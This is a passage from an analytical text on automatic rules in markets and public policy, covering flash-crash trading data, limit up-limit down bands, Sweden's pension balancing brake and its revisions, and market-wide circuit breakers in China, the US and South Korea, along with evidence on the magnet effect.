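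Another test compared trading just before and just after the price moved. High-frequency traders usually made 34% of the purchases that took existing sell offers. When the best selling price was about to rise, they made 58% of the purchases that used up the last 100 contracts at the old price, but only 15% of those for the first 100 contracts at the new price. This fits a strategy of taking slower traders' offers just before they become underpriced, which is quite different from traditional market making.

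These results count against the idea that high-frequency traders panicked or fled the futures market, but they give less reason to think such traders help in a crisis. Programs that sell their holdings within minutes work well when other buyers soon appear, but on 6 May they were selling when few buyers were left. The data cover completed trades rather than orders, so they cannot show how many offers to buy the traders cancelled. They also come from the futures market, whereas the mass withdrawal described in the joint report happened mainly in individual stocks.

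In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. Spoofing is placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply and demand. He pleaded guilty the following year. According to the CFTC's complaint, on 6 May he used a program for more than two hours to keep large sell orders just above the market price. Such orders could have discouraged buyers and left the market more fragile. But he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Orders that he meant to cancel also cannot account for the 35,000 contracts that the mutual fund company sold.

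### Cancelled trades and limits on single stocks

After the close, the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 price (Moise and Flaherty, 2017, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, an SEC staff paper). They cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

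This override came after everyone knew the prices, and any cut-off would have been arbitrary. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 did not. The decision rescued many small investors whose stop-loss orders had sold their shares at very low prices. It also took shares from people who had bought when almost nobody else would, and traders who expect their purchases to be cancelled again have less reason to buy in the next crash.

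In June 2010 the exchanges introduced a circuit breaker for single stocks. If an S&P 500 company's share price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for another five. Between April 2013 and May 2014 they replaced this with price bands, known as limit up–limit down, for all listed stocks and exchange-traded funds. Moise and Flaherty explain how the bands work:

1. A computer calculates a reference price, the average of trades over the previous five minutes, and updates it when the average has moved by at least 1%.
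2. No trade may take place outside a band around the reference price. For most large companies' shares the band is 5% either way, so a stock with a reference price of $100 cannot trade below $95.
3. If sellers are offering the stock at $95 and nobody will pay that much, it enters a "limit state". Trading continues normally if buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or sellers cancel their orders, within 15 seconds.
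4. Otherwise the stock's main exchange halts trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

The 15 seconds allow a brief shortage of buyers to pass without a halt, and Moise and Flaherty found that most limit states ended within that time. Halts became less common for the largest companies than under the 2010 circuit breaker, but more common for smaller ones. The number of trades the exchanges cancelled did not fall, although one of the plan's aims had been to reduce obviously mistaken trades.

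### The bands on 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. and had regained its opening price by 9:40, according to an SEC staff note reproduced in part in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Those 327 products averaged more than three halts each, but 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

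A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. On the morning of 24 August 2015, they often could not tell what the holdings were worth. The New York Stock Exchange opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. The published index still used Friday's prices for the rest, so it never showed the 7% fall that would have halted the whole market. Late openings cannot explain everything, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently even though all the Nasdaq's stocks had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts in fund trading to a surge in trading combined with a retreat by the firms that usually supply liquidity.

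Halting trading in a fund did not necessarily bring market makers back. Eric Noll, the head of the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that they often stayed out of the reopening auctions, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. The fund could then reopen at a poor price and soon reach its price band again. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24 but little consensus emerging* reported another complaint, that the five-minute halts were sometimes too short for the underlying markets to settle.

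ICI, the fund industry's association, argued that the bands had worked and blamed the exchanges' trading rules, an explanation that also cleared its members' products. The bands did interrupt trading as designed. But soon after the opening, six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20% below Friday's close, and the bands halted trading in only one of them. A band that starts from the opening price and moves with recent trades can let a large loss build up in steps.

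The New York Stock Exchange responded by widening the price limits in its reopening auctions, automatically extending trading halts when an auction produced no price within those limits, and no longer accepting stop-loss orders, according to NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*. Under a change the SEC approved in 2016, the exchanges now use the previous closing price as the first reference price of the day for stocks and funds with no opening trade. Before that, they used the midpoint between the first buying and selling quotes, which for a thinly traded fund could be far from any realistic value.

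## Sweden's automatic pension brake after 2008

Because of stock market losses in 2008, Swedish pensions were due to fall in January 2010 under a binding rule that Swedes call the brake. The rule determines how workers and pensioners share a shortfall, without a vote in parliament. Pensioners had months of warning, whereas in the flash crash programs acted before people could intervene. In October 2009 parliament changed the formula, which made the first cut smaller.

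### How the balance ratio works

Workers and employers pay 18.5% of earnings into Sweden's public pension system. Individuals invest 2.5 percentage points of this in funds they choose. The other 16 points finance the income pension, a pay-as-you-go scheme in which today's contributions pay today's pensions. Each worker has an account that records what the scheme owes them but holds no money. The account earns interest equal to the growth rate of average income. When the worker retires, the pensions agency converts the balance into a pension for life, using a divisor that depends on life expectancy.

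A new pension includes an advance on future income growth, set at 1.6% a year. After that, pensions change each January by roughly the growth in average income minus 1.6 percentage points. If incomes grow by 3.6% and prices by 2%, pensions keep up with prices.

The law fixes the contribution rate, so the scheme cannot charge more when it runs short. It can run short because accounts grow with average income, while contributions depend on total income. If the workforce shrinks, contributions fall behind what the scheme owes. Parliament adopted the brake in May 2001, according to *The new Swedish pension system*, to deal with such shortfalls. It depends on the following ratio:

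balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) / pension liability

- The contribution asset is one year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying a krona in and drawing it as a pension, about 32 years in 2008. It measures how large a pension debt the contributions could finance if current conditions lasted.
- The buffer fund is a reserve that covers yearly differences between contributions and pension payments. In 2008 about 60% of it was in shares.
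- The pension liability is the sum of all workers' account balances and the payments that current pensioners can expect for the rest of their lives.

The calculation relies mostly on recorded payments and balances, so officials have few forecasts to adjust when they dislike the result. But the ratio can swing from year to year.

If the ratio is below one, the agency multiplies it by the income index, which tracks average income. In an example from the Swedish Pensions Agency's annual report for 2009, the *Orange Report*, the income index rises from 100 to 104 and the ratio is 0.99. Pension accounts then follow a balance index of 104 × 0.99 = 102.96, so they grow by 2.96% instead of 4%. Pension growth slows by the same proportion. When the ratio rises above one again, the same multiplication makes accounts and pensions grow faster than income until they have caught up.

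Catching up returns a pension to its normal level but does not repay the money the pensioner lost in the meantime. Barr and Diamond (2011), in *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism*, give an example with two years of braking followed by two years of catching up. The pensioner receives less than normal in each of the first three years. A worker who starts with 1,000 kronor and adds 100 a year ends with 1,672 kronor, compared with 1,668 under steady growth, because the higher catch-up rate also applies to money paid in while the brake was on.

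### The adjustment for 2010

The Stockholm stock exchange fell by more than 40% in 2008, and the buffer fund lost 21.3% on its investments. The table uses the Swedish Pensions Agency's figures for the end of that year. It compares the original method, which counted the fund at its market value on 31 December, with the new one, which used the average of the last three year-end values.

| End of 2008 (billion kronor) | Original method | Three-year average |
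|---|---|---|
| Contribution asset | 6,477 | 6,477 |
| Buffer fund | 707 | 821 |
| Pension liability | 7,428 | 7,428 |
| Balance ratio | 0.9672 | 0.9826 |
| Change in pensions, January 2010 | −4.5% | −3.0% |

The last row follows from the ratio in three steps:

1. The income index rose by only 0.3%. Dividing 1.003 by 1.016, to take off the 1.6% that pensioners had received in advance, gives 0.987. Pensions would have fallen by 1.3% even without the brake.
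2. Multiplying by the original ratio gives 0.987 × 0.9672 = 0.955, a cut of 4.5%.
3. Multiplying by the new ratio gives 0.987 × 0.9826 = 0.970, a cut of 3.0%.

### Changing the formula before it took effect

The government asked for a review of the ratio on 12 February 2009, a month before the official figure was published. On 28 April the Pension Group, made up of the five parties behind the pension reform, backed a three-year average, according to the social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan (2009). In June the government sent parliament a bill, Regeringen's *Utjämnat värde för buffertfonden vid beräkning av balanstalet* (2009), which parliament passed in October.

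According to the bill, a 1999 ministry paper had considered averaging but chose a single date because this made the ratio easier to understand. The paper acknowledged the "obvious drawback" that temporary changes in asset prices could set off the brake, but in its main scenario that would have taken a swing of more than 35% in the fund's value. In 2008 a much smaller fall was enough, because the ratio had been only 1.0026 a year earlier.

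The margin was so thin partly because of an earlier political decision. Between 1999 and 2001 the state moved 258 billion kronor, a third of the fund's capital, into its own budget to compensate for costs it had taken over in the pension reform. The government concedes in a later bill, *Utdelning av överskott i inkomstpensionssystemet* (2026), that these transfers were too large in hindsight and helped trigger the brake.

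Most of the organisations the government consulted in 2009 opposed the change. Many complained that they had too little time to analyse it, and most pointed out that it would shift money between generations. The National Debt Office objected to counting past market values that the fund could no longer obtain. The social insurance agency doubted that averaging would make pensions steadier over time. The government replied that most pensioners cannot make up for a sudden loss by working, and that the method already averaged the contribution asset over three years.

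*The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis* (Sundén, 2009) gives the agency's projections under both methods. The table applies them to a pension of 12,000 kronor a month in 2009. Sundén's figure for the original cut in 2010 is 4.6% because she adds the two effects instead of multiplying them.

| Year | Change, original method | Monthly pension | Change, three-year average | Monthly pension |
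|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −4.6% | 11,448 | −3.0% | 11,640 |
| 2011 | −1.7% | 11,253 | −2.8% | 11,314 |
| 2012 | +0.8% | 11,343 | −0.5% | 11,258 |

On these projections, the new formula mostly postponed the loss, giving the pensioner about 2,000 kronor more over the three years but a lower monthly pension at the end.

The government also cut taxes on pensions. Bosworth and Weaver (2011), in *Social Security on Auto-Pilot*, write that this left very few pensioners with a lower after-tax pension in nominal terms. But the pensions agency's director general wrote in 2010 that many pensioners felt the reduction despite the tax cuts. A guaranteed minimum pension, which rises when the income pension falls, also gave pensioners with low incomes some protection. About 43% of retirees received at least part of it. The state budget pays for both the guarantee and the tax cuts, so taxpayers bore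 part of the loss that the brake had imposed on pensioners.

### Did politicians weaken the rule or repair it?

The timing of the changes to the brake suggests that they weakened it. The parties that had designed the brake changed it before it had reduced any pensions, with an election due in September 2010. Bosworth and Weaver quote a former finance minister, Erik Åsbrink, who asked whether the five parties were ready to face 1.6 million pensioners while their rivals offered something more attractive. Åsbrink proposed putting 200 billion kronor of state money into the scheme to keep the brake off. A rule loses much of its value as a commitment if voters learn that parliament will soften it whenever it is about to hurt.

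The defence of using the fund's three-year average value is that one day's share prices should not affect pensions so much. Averaging put no new money into the scheme, and it delays gains as well as losses. In 2009, for example, the fund earned 19.3%, so its year-end value was higher than its three-year average. The new method gave a ratio of 0.9549, while the old one would have given 0.9570 on the same accounts. The parties kept the new method although it now worked against pensioners, and the brake reduced indexation by another 4.5% for 2011.

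According to the 2009 bill, the ratio would have been 0.9929 if the fund had kept its value in 2008. Investment losses explain nearly four-fifths of the shortfall, but the brake would have come on without them. The fund recovered in 2009, but the ratio fell even by the old method because contributions declined in the recession and the contribution asset shrank by 1.8%.

Bosworth and Weaver call the outcome a "mixed verdict". They regard averaging as consistent with the parties' original agreement and the tax cuts as an evasion of it. The distinction is reasonable because averaging changed when pensioners bore the loss, while the tax cuts shifted it to others.

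Barr and Diamond instead argue that the brake treated pensioners too harshly to begin with. A recession both slows income growth and lowers the balance ratio, so it reduces pensions twice. Pensioners also have fewer ways to adjust than workers do. Barr and Diamond suggest applying only a fifth of the brake's effect to pensions already in payment, which would have reduced the original 2010 cut from 4.5% to about 1.9%. The brake might then have to stay on for longer, but more generations would share the loss.

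### How similar rules fared elsewhere

Bosworth and Weaver write that politicians can escape an automatic pension rule without repealing it by manipulating the data, offsetting the rule's effects with other policies, suspending it or permanently weakening it. They expect such escapes to be most common just before an election.

Germany fits this pattern. Helmut Kohl's government passed a rule in 1997 that lowered pensions as life expectancy rose. Its successors abolished the rule after winning the 1998 election, then adopted a similar one under a new name in 2004. In 2008, with an election a year away, parliament suspended another part of the pension formula for two years. Pensions rose by 1.1% that year instead of 0.46%, and the government planned to make up for the suspension in 2012 and 2013.

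Canada's rule depends on a 75-year forecast. If the forecast shows a deficit and ministers cannot agree on a remedy, contributions rise and pensions stop rising with prices for three years. Shortly before the first report under the rule, the government dismissed the chief actuary, Bernard Dussault, who said finance officials had pressed him to change his assumptions. The government denied dismissing him over his findings. His replacement found a small surplus, and by 2011 the rule had never been triggered.

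Bosworth and Weaver attribute much of Sweden's relative success to the Pension Group, which continued to meet after the reform. As long as the five parties acted together, none could win votes by promising to abolish the brake. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because Sweden offers the only clear test among the three countries. Germany suspended its formula before the worst of the financial crisis, and Canada's rule had not yet had to impose a loss.

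### The return to balance and the new surplus rule

The brake has been activated only once, in 2010, and the government's 2026 bill puts the period of reduced pensions at 2010 to 2017. Pensions fell by 2.7% in 2014, according to *Oktoberprognosen för inkomstpension och pensionsrelaterade förmåner* (2014), a forecast by the Swedish pensions agency, Pensionsmyndigheten. In *Förslag till inkomstindex, inkomstbasbelopp, balanstal samt balansindex* (2014), the agency calculated a balance index of 150.55 for 2015 against an income index of 158.91, so pensions were still about 5% lower than they would have been without the brake.

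In March 2014 the Pension Group agreed to redesign the brake. The resulting bill, Regeringen's *En jämnare och mer aktuell utveckling av inkomstpensionerna* (2015), lets only a third of any deficit or surplus affect indexation each year while the brake is on. Barr and Diamond had recommended slowing it in a similar way. With the original 2008 ratio of 0.9672, the new rule would have given a multiplier of 1 − 0.0328/3 = 0.9891 and a cut of about 2.4% in 2010. SPF Seniorerna's *Yttrande över departementsskrivelsen* (2015), signed by pensioners' organisations, rejected the changes as cosmetic. The ratio now uses the buffer fund's year-end value again, reversing the emergency change of 2009.

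At the end of 2025 the scheme had assets of 13,604 billion kronor and liabilities of 11,859 billion, according to Pensionsmyndigheten's *Orange rapport 2025*. This gives a balance ratio of 1.1472 for 2027, down from 1.1695 for 2026. The fund now makes up 16% of the scheme's assets, up from about 10% in 2008, so share prices affect the ratio more. But the ratio's margin above one is also far wider, and with everything else unchanged, the fund would have to lose about 78% of its value to bring the ratio below one.

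The long run of surpluses led parliament to add an automatic rule for distributing large surpluses, which took effect on 1 August 2026 and first applies to 2027. The Riksdag's notice of the vote, *Surplus in the income pension system to be distributed*, calls it an "accelerator pedal". When the ratio exceeds 1.15, a third of the excess goes into higher pensions and account balances. A ratio of 1.1695 would add (1.1695 − 1.15) / 3, or 0.65%, which is 78 kronor a month on a pension of 12,000. The ratio for 2027 is slightly too low for a payout, and the government expects none in 2028 either.

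Pensioners' organisations wanted a lower threshold, while three of the public funds that manage the buffer wanted payouts to also require a large enough buffer. Jönköping University opposed the rule because it found the analysis insufficient to judge the long-term consequences for the scheme's stability. It also pointed out that the effects of a payout are permanent, whereas the brake lets pensions catch up later. The government accepted this difference and said it had set the threshold high enough to make the risk of triggering the brake negligible for the foreseeable future.

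## Automatic trading halts in China, the United States and South Korea

Like Sweden's pension brake, a market-wide circuit breaker follows a fixed formula, but it acts within seconds. It stops trading in all shares once a leading index has moved by a set percentage from the previous day's close. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. The American circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and the Korea Exchange activated its own ten times between January and early November 2026.

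The main dispute about these rules is over the magnet effect, a possible tendency for prices to move faster towards a trading-halt threshold as they near it. If the effect is strong, a circuit breaker helps cause the falls it is meant to interrupt.

### What a halt is for

American exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Brady report recommended them. The official aim, quoted in IEX's *price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, was to increase the flow of information and give investors a better chance to assess it. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, brokers can also use a halt to contact clients about margin calls and get new instructions or additional margin. Without a pause, a broker who cannot reach a client may sell the client's shares into a falling market. A halt also gives potential buyers time to notice that prices have dropped and place orders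 for the auction that restarts trading.

Halts also have drawbacks. They prevent investors who need to sell from doing so, and investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts.

The American system works as follows, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), a review by the stock exchanges and FINRA:

1. Before the market opens, a data system that the exchanges share calculates three trigger levels from the S&P 500's previous close. If the index closed at 3,000, the first level is 2,790.
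2. From 9:30 a.m. the system checks the index every second.
3. When the index reaches a trigger level, the system alerts the exchanges, which halt trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The options exchanges stop as well.
4. After 15 minutes, each security's main exchange reopens it with an auction.

In one step that still depends on people, CME staff hear of the halt on a conference call and stop futures trading by hand. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those minutes.

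The table compares the three countries' rules, but for South Korea it includes only the halt that the exchange used in 2026. The CSI 300 covers 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and the KOSPI covers South Korea's main stock market.

| Market | Index | Move from previous close | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 | 5% up or down | 15 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 | 7% up or down | Rest of the day |
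| United States | S&P 500 | 7% down | 15 minutes |
| United States | S&P 500 | 13% down | 15 minutes |
| United States | S&P 500 | 20% down | Rest of the day |
| South Korea | KOSPI | 8% down | 20 minutes |

Each of the 15-minute American halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m.

### China's four days

Chinese regulators proposed a circuit breaker in September 2015, after the CSI 300 had lost 45% in three months. It took effect on 1 January 2016. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, describe the two days on which it operated:

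- On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Less than seven minutes after the restart the index was down 7%, and the market closed for the day at 1:33 p.m.
- On Thursday 7 January, the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. It reached 7% at 9:58 a.m., about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day.

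The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January. The stock market lost more than 10% of its value in the four days the rule was in force.

Critics said the thresholds were too low and too close together. The CSI 300 had been at least 5% below its previous close during 25 separate periods in 2015. The S&P 500 fell 7% or more during the day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021.

The narrow gap mattered because the second threshold closed the market until the next day. When trading resumed at 5% down, everybody knew that a further fall of two percentage points would trigger it. An investor who needed cash, perhaps for a margin call, had good reason to sell at once. Buyers had good reason to wait, since they might be unable to resell that day and prices might be lower in the morning. The first halt was meant to attract buyers, but it also gave sellers 15 minutes to prepare for the second.

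American exchanges had made much the same mistake. They originally set their thresholds in points of the Dow Jones index, so the thresholds became tighter as the index rose. A fall of 350 points was about 5.4% when the exchanges chose that figure at the start of 1997, but only 4.54% by October. On 27 October 1997 the Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. The Dow lost another 200 points within 24 minutes of the restart, which closed the market for the day, down 7.2% in total.

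The Working Group reports a consensus that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling after the first halt. SEC staff pointed out that the Dow had fallen by 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. China's thresholds of 5% and 7% were very close to the levels that had failed in New York 18 years earlier.

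### The American halts of March 2020

The United States adopted its current thresholds after the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell by about 9%, short of the 10% trigger. The exchanges first halted trading under them during the COVID-19 sell-off.

| Date in 2020 | Index down 7% at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
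| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices recovered somewhat after the halts of 9 and 12 March but fell again later in the day. On 16 March, trading stopped one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions, and resumed at lower prices. On 18 March, the S&P 500 fell further after trading resumed, then rallied. On all four days, the index eventually fell below the level at which trading had stopped.

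The Working Group judged the halts by whether the market functioned afterwards, a more reasonable test. It concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions combined were about as large as opening auctions in January, before the panic. Second-by-second swings in quoted prices were unusually large before the halts and subsided soon after the reopening auctions. When individual stocks hit their own price bands after trading resumed, they were mostly rising.

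The smaller price swings after the halts are weak evidence that the halts helped. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices normally swing most, so trading would probably have calmed down during the morning anyway. The exchanges were also reviewing their own rule, with advisers from large trading and investment firms. A press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, supports the Working Group's conclusion with a separate study of the same halts, but the release comes from the exchanges' trade association, the World Federation of Exchanges.

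Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, thinks instead that the market might have been fine without the halts. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes him as finding "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. Evidence of orderly trading cannot settle the disagreement, because trading could have been orderly either because the halts worked or because they weren't needed.

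The review did find a mismatch between the stock and futures markets. S&P 500 futures trade overnight, but at that time they could not fall more than 5% before the stock market opened. They hit this limit before the first three halts, so investors could not use them to judge how far shares were likely to drop. In October 2020 the CME widened the overnight limit to 7%. It also agreed to reopen the futures five minutes before a halt in shares ends, which gives the reopening auctions a recent price to work from. The Working Group recommended making the halts' thresholds and length permanent without changes.

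### Ten halts in South Korea

On 6 November 2026, South Korea's KOSPI share index fell by more than 8% and the Korea Exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes from 9:03 a.m. This was the tenth time the country's circuit breaker had operated that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). By comparison, the American circuit breaker operated on only five days between 1988 and early 2021.

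The count covers either halts of the KOSPI alone or occasions on which the exchange stopped at least one market. Xinhua's *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging over 8 pct* (2026) reported that on 15 October both the KOSPI and the KOSDAQ, the index of the exchange's second market, fell by more than 8% and triggered the circuit breaker. The halt of 29 July had been the eighth, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Only one activation fits between the eighth and the tenth, so the double halt of 15 October must have counted once.

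The halts came in clusters. By The Korea Times' count, the fifth was on 26 June, and three more followed on 7, 13 and 29 July. CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers for sixth time* (2026) put the index at 7,404 two minutes after the trigger on 7 July. By the close on 19 August it had fallen another 13%, to about 6,465. Most of the selling followed news about technology companies, such as doubts about their spending on artificial intelligence, but the 13 July halt came after The Korea Times reported new strikes between the United States and Iran.

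The exchange also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which suspends only program trading and lasts five minutes. It applies to sharp rises as well as falls. A rise in KOSPI 200 futures triggers it if they stay up by at least 5% for a minute, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026). This happened on 20 August, the day after the KOSPI fell by nearly 6%. The exchange used the sidecar against falling prices on 5 November, according to The Korea Herald's *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), but had to halt the whole market the next morning.

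A 20-minute pause cannot be expected to stop a decline that lasts for weeks. The halts should be judged by whether trading after each restart was more orderly than it would otherwise have been, which cannot be determined from the number of halts or the later path of the index. The frequency of the halts does suggest that an 8% fall was much less exceptional in Seoul in 2026 than a 7% fall normally is in New York.

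### A model of the magnet effect

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market with one stock and compared how it behaves with and without a circuit breaker. The magnet effect arises in four steps:

1. While the market is open, investors can adjust their holdings whenever news arrives. They can also borrow to buy more of the stock, because they can sell quickly if its price falls.
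2. During a halt they are stuck with what they hold. This makes the stock riskier to own, especially with borrowed money, so in the model nobody can carry such debts into a halt.
3. As a halt approaches, investors therefore want to hold less. The price has to drop until other investors are willing to take the shares.
4. Investors foresee this drop and start selling before the threshold. Their selling makes prices swing more, which makes a halt more likely.

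The feedback loop can occur without panic or mistakes, because each investor is reacting sensibly to the prospect of being unable to trade. In an early version of the model (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), a circuit breaker already made the price more likely to reach the trigger.

In the model, circuit breakers hurt investors who trade to share risk, such as those selling shares they can no longer afford to hold. But circuit breakers may help if much of the trading is irrational speculation, because a halt prevents people from making trades that would harm them.

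A test of the magnet effect has to detect more movement toward the threshold than chance would produce. If an index moves at random, with no upward or downward trend, the chance that it reaches the threshold before the close is 2 × Φ(−d/s). Here d is the index's distance above the threshold in percentage points, s is the standard deviation of its remaining movement that day, and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for mortgage defaults.

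| Distance to the threshold | Chance of a halt if s is 1% | Chance of a halt if s is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | 32% |
| 1 point | 32% | 62% |
| 0.5 points | 62% | 80% |

The middle column rises steeply even though the calculation leaves out any fear of a halt, because an index close to a threshold often reaches it anyway. A magnet effect is the additional risk when the threshold itself makes investors sell or prices swing more, as illustrated by the difference between the middle and last columns. To establish a magnet effect, researchers therefore have to show that behaviour changes near the threshold.

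Chen and colleagues looked for this change in trade-by-trade data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Because halts are so rare, they compared trading at different distances from the nearest threshold. As the model predicts, price swings grew at an accelerating rate as the market approached the threshold, large moves became increasingly likely to be downward, and trading volume rose above normal.

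The change could also happen without a circuit breaker, because a market close to the 7% threshold has already fallen a long way that day, and large falls bring margin calls, nervous investors and heavy trading. The match with the model is therefore encouraging but does not show that the threshold caused the change.

The Working Group, by contrast, found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that on 11 March 2020 the index fell by 6.07% without reaching 7%, and that after each halt it settled at a level unrelated to either threshold. This evidence is also weak. A magnet effect only makes a halt more likely, and the index did reach 7% on four of the five days on which it fell by at least 6%. It is also hard to tell from prices after a halt whether selling sped up before it.

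### Conflicting results from China

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, studied the four Chinese halts using more than 30 million observations of trading in individual shares. They ran over 150,000 logit regressions, which estimate how the chance of a further price fall depends on the market's distance from the threshold. Prices were more likely to keep falling as the market approached a halt. The result held after they accounted for each share's own daily price limit and for traders who sell simply because prices are falling.

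The effect was larger before the 7% threshold than before the 5% one. This is the study's most persuasive finding, because investors have more reason to avoid being locked in for the rest of the day than for 15 minutes. Riskier and less liquid shares also reacted more strongly, as expected if investors feared being unable to sell. But all the observations around the halts come from two days. Thousands of shares fell together on those days, so the data provide much less independent evidence than 30 million observations might suggest.

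Another test, using minute-by-minute values of the CSI 300 for all of 2015, found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. Once the index had risen or fallen by 5%, its estimated tendency to keep moving in the same direction was tiny and statistically insignificant. The study took this as support for bringing the circuit breaker back.

However, China had no market-wide circuit breaker in 2015. Nobody who sold at 5% down that year was trying to get out before a halt at 7%, so the data cannot show how investors react to the prospect of a halt. The test does provide a baseline. If falls beyond 5% did not normally lead to further falls in 2015 but did in January 2016, the difference, if anything, supports the magnet effect.

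Jian and colleagues examined trading in stock index futures as the 5% threshold approached, using 624 one-minute intervals from January 2016. Neither the chance of a further fall nor ordinary volatility rose significantly near the threshold, but sudden price jumps became more likely. In CSI 300 futures, each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump in a given minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6%. Trading volume also rose, but the number of orders waiting at the best prices stayed about the same. This pattern fits investors rushing to trade better than it fits buyers withdrawing.

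To check whether any large fall would have had this effect, the researchers repeated the test on five trading days in June 2015, when the index twice fell by more than 5% with no circuit breaker in force. The relationship had the same direction but was a little under half as strong and no longer statistically significant. The January sample contained only ten jumps in CSI 300 futures, so the difference between the two periods may be due to chance.

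*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Price movements accelerated considerably before the limit, as a magnet effect would predict. But trading volume fell in most cases, whereas the model by Chen and colleagues predicts a rush of trading.

### The missing comparison and the choice of threshold

Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not observe the counterfactual", meaning what would have happened on the same days without circuit breakers. This problem affects the whole debate. Markets approach a threshold only after something has gone badly wrong, and whatever went wrong also affects volatility, volume and margin calls. Comparing periods before and after a rule begins is little better, because regulators tend to introduce circuit breakers in turbulent times, and China's lasted only four days.

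Comparisons between countries have similar weaknesses. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest cumulative losses. Those markets differed from others in many ways, so their losses don't show that the rules made matters worse, but the losses are evidence against relying on circuit breakers to prevent a crash.

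The American rule could partly solve this problem. A 7% fall stops trading only before 3:25 p.m., so researchers could compare how the market behaves as it nears a 7% fall before and after that time. But falls of that size are so rare that they would have very few cases, and trading near the close is unusual in other ways.

On present evidence, a magnet effect is most plausible at China's second threshold, which was only two percentage points below the first and closed the market for the rest of the day. It is less plausible at the American 7% threshold, which triggers a short halt and is six points away from the next threshold.

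Chen recommends basing thresholds on how much a market normally moves, which would make them wider in China than in the United States. If an index has a daily standard deviation of 1%, an 8% fall is eight standard deviations and almost certainly an emergency. If the standard deviation rises to 3%, the same fall is less than three standard deviations, and the rule will halt trading on fairly ordinary news. A threshold set in calm years can therefore become too tight in turbulent ones, much as the Dow's point thresholds did when the index rose.

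He also argues that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone. This could prevent unnecessary halts, but it would return part of the decision to officials, who would have to agree within minutes on whether a market was still working. Investors would no longer know exactly when trading would stop, so they might not rush to sell before a fixed threshold, or they might worry about being unable to sell during any large fall.

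## Algorithms that paid or withheld emergency aid during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020, some governments used predictions about individuals to decide who got emergency money, unlike a market-wide trading halt, which applies to everyone at once. Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used phone records to find poor people and pay them. California used fraud scores to stop unemployment payments it had already approved. Both systems made many mistakes, with different consequences.

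### How Novissi chose places and people

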